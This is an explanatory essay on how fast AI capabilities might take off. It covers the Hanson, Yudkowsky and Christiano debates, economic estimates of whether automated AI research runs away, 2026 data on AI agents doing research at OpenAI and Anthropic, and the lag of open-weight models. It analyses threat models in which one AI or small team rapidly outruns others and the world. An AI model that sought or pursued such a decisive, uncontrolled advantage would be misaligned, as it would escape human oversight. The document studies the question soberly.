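Hanson preferred to judge the future by the largest past changes in the growth rate, which he took to be the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought roughly half of farming's spread came from the first farmers taking over land and half from their neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, and northern Europe gained much more, but neither could have industrialised without a large trading economy around it. Only the first humans replaced their rivals almost completely, which Hanson attributed to how little the two sides could share. He therefore expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing between AI systems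 turned out to be more like those between species.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued this in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky described a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" and said that AI projects resembled species because they exchanged so little with one another. Hanson agreed this could happen and was glad someone was working on it, but he thought the chance was small.

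Three transitions are a small sample, and only two of them support Hanson. Those two happened among people with the same kind of brain. The third supports Yudkowsky and involved a change in the brain itself, which is closer to what an AI that redesigns itself would do.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano shared Hanson's doubts but gave a simpler argument for them in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is usually easier to make and many people are trying. The slightly worse AI will still be useful enough to transform research and the economy. By the time the extremely powerful AI arrives, capable AI will already be widespread and people will already be alarmed.

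Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3%, which doubles output in about 23 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. The prediction would hold, for example, if output followed the formula 1/(T − t), because each doubling would take half as long as the last, and the four-year doubling would end two years before the first one-year doubling began. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the world might look almost normal until one AI became powerful enough to transform it.

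Passing the test wouldn't rule out a dominant power. World output could double in four years with nearly all the growth in one country, as in Sytsma's simulations where the leading bloc leaves the other behind. Christiano's argument is strongest against a small group pulling ahead by surprise, because it would have to overtake others already using very good AI.

Yudkowsky replied in a long written discussion with Christiano, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2021. He doubted that the economy would give this much warning. Regulation and slow institutions keep new technology out of large parts of it, such as housing and medicine, so AI could become extremely dangerous while output was still growing at its usual rate. He also thought that a smooth trend in one quantity could hide a sudden change in another. His favourite example, which he had already used in 2008,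 was a nuclear pile. Raising the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to from 0.9994 to 1.0006 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows on its own.

Regulation is a good objection to using world output as a warning sign. It weakens Christiano's underlying claim less, because AI developers can use their own systems for research long before hospitals or builders do. Each developer's rivals would then also have capable AI, whatever the output figures showed.

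Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a prediction that could be tested sooner, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's expectation of faster progress, but only modestly, because both men had thought it unlikely. It doesn't favour a local takeoff, because two companies reached the standard in the same month.

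### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky's most memorable evidence for sudden jumps was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he imagined two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and now see the first humans. One predicts that these creatures will design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd, and adds that if humans do, chimpanzees will be about 95% as good at it, because they share 95% of their genome with humans.

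The sceptical observer is badly wrong, and Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from what actually happened. First, improvements to brains evidently didn't become much harder to find on the way to human intelligence, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and evolution produced the difference in only a few million years. Second, there may be a threshold at which a few last changes turn a fairly clever animal into one that can do science. If so, an AI could cross a similar threshold and then expand onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes.

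Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in size was far from enough to show that returns don't diminish. Yudkowsky himself said the evidence for a threshold was only suggestive, since a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations.

A deeper objection is that the comparison confuses the effects of brains with the effects of culture. Anatomically modern humans have existed for around 300,000 years and spent more than nine-tenths of that time without farming, so their brains alone didn't give them modern technology. In the 2011 debate, Hanson stressed that language let people collect what others had learned and build on it for generations. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. Going from almost no accumulated knowledge to a growing stock of it is a huge change, and it can happen only once. Today's AI systems are trained on much of what humans have written,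 so they have already received most of that benefit.

Part of the argument survives this objection. A fairly small difference in design between the two brains made human culture possible, and that had enormous consequences. AI could also accumulate knowledge in a new way, since one copy of a program can pass everything it has learned to every other copy, which people can't do with their children. But the objection does mean that the human example gives little reason to expect another threshold of the same size just above human level.

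Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a simple change that would make them much better at it could easily have failed to evolve. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every step, and they will usually take a large, easy gain as soon as they see it. A sudden jump would therefore require an improvement that thousands of well-paid people had looked for and missed.

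The analogy is also less relevant to whether one AI would outrun the others than it first appears. A reader of *Surprised by Brains* observed that chimpanzees couldn't copy the new human abilities because genes don't pass between species, whereas inventions have spread among humans by imitation. Yudkowsky responded that people would be in the chimpanzees' position, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human brain. That is a strong reason to think AI systems as a group could leave humans behind, but not a reason to think one AI would leave the others behind.

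### Could a new kind of AI still jump ahead?

By 2025, the leading AI systems were large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text. They had improved in public over several years, at great expense, and many researchers thought the basement scenario was out of date. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI modelled on the brain might work, defended it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He agreed that language models would probably not take off that way, but he expected a different kind of AI to replace them.

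Byrnes thinks language models improve gradually because they imitate people. A model that has only partly learned to reason can still write a useful email or computer program, since it has seen millions of examples. Humans can also work out new fields with nobody to copy, as they did when they invented science. Byrnes believes that a fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain makes this possible and that AI researchers haven't found it yet.

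An AI built on such an algorithm wouldn't get the early help that language models get from imitation. Its first versions might look like toys, and investors and governments would ignore them. Byrnes argues that once it could figure things out well enough to be impressive, reaching superintelligence would take very little further research, perhaps between zero and thirty person-years. He also expects training to need surprisingly little computing power, so a small team could afford it. None of this requires the AI to improve itself, although it might.

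Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is almost as useful. Byrnes gives a reason why that could be false for one kind of AI, which makes his case more specific than Yudkowsky's and easier to assess. The human brain shows that an algorithm with these abilities exists, but not that the algorithm is simple or that a research team would go from useless to superhuman versions within months.

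Low computing needs would also make a lead harder to keep. If the decisive idea fits in a short paper and runs on modest hardware, any rival who learns of it can use it, and large companies could run it on far more chips than its inventors have. The inventors would have to gain a decisive advantage before the idea leaked. Language models may weaken the inventors' position further, because other groups might already have very capable AI that could help them find the same idea or defend themselves against whoever found it first.

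### How the old predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's clearest miss was about computing power. In December 2008, he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. He called this a rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. Nobody has proved it impossible, but AI has progressed by using far more computing power. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom, on two graphics processors in about a week. Over the next eight years, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, a total increase of about 65,000 times.

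Because AI depends so heavily on computing power, a secret takeoff by a small team is much less plausible. The leading developers need enormous data centres, chips made by other companies and more electricity than anyone could hide, so they depend on the outside economy much as Hanson said they would. But the expense has left only a few companies able to compete at the top, whereas he imagined a broad economy of AI firms. Unused hardware also remains a concern, though in a different form. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training one already owns enough chips to run many copies.

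Hanson was largely right that AI designs would converge. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and most other developers of language models adopted it too. An improvement to the transformer can now help almost all of them, which would have been impossible with the incompatible systems of 2008.

Yudkowsky's point about learned knowledge has held up better than his point about designs. Developers can average the internal settings of two models that started from the same training run, but they generally can't take what one model has learned and insert it into an unrelated one. Instead, they train one model on another's answers, which transfers knowledge more slowly and less completely than copying a file would.

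Yudkowsky and Hanson were each half right about where an AI's knowledge would come from. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky dismissed it as hopeless. Language models overtook it without using its database. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and language models have come much closer to that than he expected. But he had said in the same discussion that AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and language models do so by training on human writing. When AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world in 2017 without studying any human games, Yudkowsky took this as a victory for architecture over accumulated knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was a narrow task. The more general systems that followed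 relied heavily on human writing.

Hanson also thought brain emulations were somewhat more likely to arrive first, but AI is now far ahead of them. Yudkowsky was right, too, that an AI able to do one demanding human job could probably learn many others. He doubted that a large number of narrowly specialized AIs would dominate the future, and today's leading models are generalists.

The most central prediction in the dispute was about how AI would reach human level. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky listed several ways this might happen. In one, programmers who only partly understand intelligence push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. He thought this was unlikely and said that if it happened, it would count against him to some degree. The history of language models up to the early 2020s looks very much like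 this scenario.

His analysis also ruled out a stronger possibility, that researchers might push an AI past the level of a very clever human and see progress continue smoothly, without an explosion. AI now beats human experts in some fields, and the companies that build it still improve it with large teams and budgets. But Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI that good at everything, including the theory of AI, because the self-improvement loop depends on that skill.

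## Does AI research speed itself up enough to run away?

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. Nobody can measure r directly for research done entirely by AI, because people still direct the work at every company. But easy improvements also run out for human researchers, so comparing how fast software improved with how fast their research effort grew gives a rough estimate of r.

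Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered this evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

Progress could be fast for a while even without such an explosion. If software doubled in the first month after full automation and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold within the year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into three months.

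### Where the estimates of r come from

The most relevant data come from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that between 2012 and 2022 the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Comparing this with the growth in the number of researchers gave a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. We can't tell from these data alone whether r is above 1.

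Epoch's central estimates for related fields vary more widely: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing AI, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also made a cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds, which they advise treating with particular caution. Efficiency typically rose by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4.

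Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains missing from the data. Companies also improve models after the main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Models also gain new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out. Each of these might double r, so they estimated a range of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers were also getting more chips every year while this progress happened. To estimate r for a fixed stock of chips, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

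An error in measured software progress changes r in proportion. If efficiency doubled half as often as Epoch thought, an r of 1.4 would become 0.7. Errors of that size are quite possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Research input is also measured poorly, since counting researchers gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist.

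Part of what looks like software progress may also depend on hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms invented between 2012 and 2023, in which new algorithms saved proportionally more computing power in larger models. If so, some past gains came from running new algorithms on ever more chips, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't count on repeating them. This is a reason to prefer the lower half of Eth and Davidson's range.

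### Forethought's forecast

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden put these estimates into the simulation behind Forethought's figures for software progress. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

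The first unknown is how much faster software would improve initially. Five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so that average means software would improve about 10 times as fast. The researchers' guesses about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a middle value of 8, which is lower than most of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier improvements by then.

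For r, Forethought started from the image-recognition estimate and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| The stock of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
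| Improvements get harder to find between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate and the downward ones cut it by 70%, so the final value depends on judgements that could easily have been different. Forethought therefore let r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Its often-quoted 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from that range. The simulation samples uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance of a value above 1. If the middle value had been 0.9 instead of 1.2, with the same proportional spread, the chance would have been 45%.

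The third unknown is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10^28 calculations to train, while a person learns over a lifetime with about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore be a ten-thousandfold gain, give or take a factor of a hundred. Software might then go well past the brain, because the brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, far fewer than would suit an artificial network of that size. Forethought estimates a total gain of between 10^6 and 10^16. Even the low end is far above the largest comparable gain Epoch had measured, a factor of a hundred in three years for GPT-2.

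With these inputs, the simulation gives a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a 40% chance within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are 20% within one year and 10% within four months. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at recent rates, from better software and more chips combined. For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were released three years apart.

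A company could make three years of AI progress in one without a runaway loop. Software would have to supply the gains that usually come from both software and chips, so this would take six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings at the recent rate of one every three months. With an eightfold initial speed-up, that would take nine months if r were exactly 1, and just under twelve if r stayed at 0.9, even though progress would slow from the first day. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress in one is a better guide to the chance of a runaway, because it usually requires r to stay high and the limits to be far away. Forethought puts the chance of that much progress at only about one in five.

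Training time could slow the loop, since a company that needs two months to train each model can't produce a better generation every week. Eth and Davidson answer that the company can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can finish in a third of the time and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing power. When Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, the broad forecast stayed the same.

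### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas for training models. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no extra chips might have a million promising ideas and too few chips to test them all. It could waste fewer chips by running its experiments more carefully, but once it had eliminated the waste, progress would slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

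Epoch AI made this objection precise with a formula that economists use for factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, sets it out before arguing against it:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In a factory, Y is output, K is machinery and L is labour. In AI research, Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour by humans or AI. Davidson sets the weight α at one half. ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is above 0, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 0, both are essential and whichever is scarce sets a ceiling on Y.

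The ceiling is easy to find. Set K at its present level of 1, let ρ be −0.2, and let L grow without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labour term vanishes and leaves

Y = (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^(−5) = 32

So even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software improve only about 30 times as fast as it does today. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is below 6. The formula's results for several amounts of labour are:

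| Research labour, compared with today | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Epoch took a ρ of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, so it expected an explosion driven by software alone to end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson puts economists' estimates across the economy between −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought's simulation assumes that ρ is 0, which means there is no ceiling, so its forecast doesn't account for this objection.

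The choice matters little at ten times today's labour, where the table's three columns hardly differ. At a thousand times, a company with ρ at −0.2 would still work ten times as fast as now, more than the eightfold speed-up in Forethought's central case. A chip shortage that severe would allow the initial speed-up but prevent most of the acceleration that might follow.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery changes by a factor of about two, but the objection depends on extending the formula to changes by a factor of a million or more. The estimates also account for extra workers, but not for smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, instead of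 its typical one.

Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. A factory that hires more people this year has to put them on the machines it already owns, but over decades it can reorganise production around them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could do this reorganising in days or weeks. They might also choose lines of research that need few chips, such as better tools and prompts, since the company needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by chips.

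His most important reply is that the scarce input is experiments, and chips are only the means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so one of the two inputs that the objection treats as fixed would grow.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so they need more compute as those runs grow. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a company whose chip supply has stopped growing altogether, especially if new algorithms show their full value only at large scale.

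Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings themselves hard to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is rather unlikely, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Nobody has been in that situation, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably dispute his judgement.

Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise the effective computing power behind AI training 100,000-fold within a year. He expects a chip shortage to have little effect early in an explosion, but thinks it could well stop one after software has improved by a few factors of ten.

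### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. Their data cover staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing power became much cheaper over this period compared with researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, they were substituting computing power for researchers. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Either input can replace the other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of one input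 limits how much research can be done, however much of the other is added.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, far above the threshold. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. That single change lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

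The answer changed because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A calculation got cheaper relative to wages, but a large experiment got more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. In the first, they were buying more calculations as these got cheaper, whereas in the second they kept paying for large experiments despite the rising price, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

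If σ is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can run away as long as r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it can run away only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off a runaway without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though the second version is supposed to measure that number.

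### How much of the research AI does now

All these models describe a company whose AI does all the research. In 2026, developers began to publish figures on how much of the research AI already does.

By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the humans'. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. By November, some were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

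The agents were also getting better at the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from March to October, the rate at which they succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. It was 79% for watching over training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

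Most of these numbers measure effort and activity, not progress. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* separates inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on a capability index. Eight hours of an agent's work aren't worth eight hours of a researcher's, and as agents take over the easy tasks, the hard ones fill more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast research moves. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

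Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Better agents could explain the increase, but OpenAI also acquired many more chips over the same period and doesn't separate the two effects.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved work on other models onto the freed chips, making up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas.

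### A doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy as capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. The company said in a securities filing that it might be about to reach that point.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent several months investigating inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the findings. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on a broad capability index as in the previous twelve months. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, but the published report does not explain why they thought so.

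Cotra argued that AI must be making the researchers far more than twice as productive. Chips also contribute to progress, so if software alone caused the doubling, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to staff's informal figure of twelve.

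This calculation assumes ρ = 0, so it can't be used to estimate how tight the chip bottleneck is. With ρ at −0.2, a threefold speed-up would need about 12 times the labour, and with ρ at −0.4, about 22 times. Anthropic's doubling is compatible with all three values of ρ. Unless new chips account for much of that doubling, it counts against the most pessimistic economic estimates, under which no amount of extra labour could more than double the speed of software progress.

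Cotra also pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r, and we can't tell from a single doubling whether r is above 1, because handing research to AI brings a burst of progress either way. Until most of the research is automated, a burst that will fade can look the same as one that will keep building, so even another doubling next year wouldn't settle the question.

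There is also a rival explanation for the doubling. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had already undergone a very similar change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much AI research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers) to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models fit the data best, with the trend for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

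Anthropic showed no such change in 2024. Its change came in late 2025, was about the same size, and brought it level with OpenAI. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company's rate of improvement doubled once, when it learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic's doubled later. If coding agents had caused a separate acceleration, we might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original rate by now, but they aren't.

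A smaller dispute concerns the shape of Anthropic's curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's investigators had rejected the idea of a jump with no lasting acceleration, and dprkay didn't dispute that.

METR's investigators had access to private evidence that its critics lack, which is a good reason to take their view of the cause seriously. But the public evidence is a twofold change in slope, and it looks just like another change that AI agents didn't produce. It is reasonable to conclude that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, though the case that the process already sustains itself is much weaker.

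### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A larger change appeared at OpenAI in 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and their loss measures how badly they predict it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record and proposes that developers use loss as a common measure for safety rules.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the 13 models in that record, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. If AI had caused this change, it would be much stronger evidence of a runaway loop than a doubling on a capability index.

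The bend in the curve may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that ended this period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, just where the curve bends. The company could then apply its researchers' saved-up ideas and use the chips it had accumulated in several larger runs, one after another. gw didn't claim to know that this was the whole story, but thought any explanation involving AI should have to explain the bend better than this one does.

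The older figures support gw's account. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the total drop over the slow early trend. Loss therefore seems to have fallen quickly at first and then barely moved for most of three years. A company recovering from a long stall will show a sharp bend whether or not AI helped.

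Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same point about what loss misses.

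Conversely, broad capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until someone explains the gap, a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

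Pachocki expects AI's largest effect on pretraining to come later. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI can use its saved ideas and idle chips only once. If its models' pretraining loss kept falling at the new rate long after those were used up, without a matching increase in chips, a recovery from the stall would no longer explain the decline.

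## Are the leading AI developers pulling apart or catching up with one another?

The lead among AI companies changed several times between late 2025 and late 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it 23 days later. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.3. Google's next model reached 156.6 two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April. Each score could easily be off by three points, so for a few months the four companies were too close to rank.

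By autumn the best scores were higher and slightly more spread out. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, five points above Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous winter, the best score had taken more than four months to rise by about five points.

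The ranking also depends on who does the testing. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own index. In late October, Opus 5.5 led that index with 58, while Astra, Argon and Fable 5.1 all had 53. But Astra is clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is the more capable model at 99%.

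Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked second on the Artificial Analysis list with a score of 55. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) within two weeks, so that anyone could download and run the model.

### The lag of open models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models like Kimi trail closed ones. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

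By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops. Customers could also use Kimi through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in early December, about twice as far as Kimi.

Estimates for earlier years vary widely. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different version of the Artificial Analysis index and puts the best open model of December 2024, DeepSeek V3, almost ten months behind. Open models didn't get worse in those five months, so much of the difference must come from the choice of tests.

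Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several cybersecurity benchmarks and found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

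| When | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Raschka | General ability, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 months |
| December 2024 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months |
| January 2025 | Raschka | General ability, DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months |
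| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months |

These figures show no steady widening or narrowing of the gap. Open models have usually been two to four months behind on broad indices and about half a year behind on harder, more specialised tests. The longer lag also appears outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. One likely reason for the difference is that developers train most heavily for the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks.

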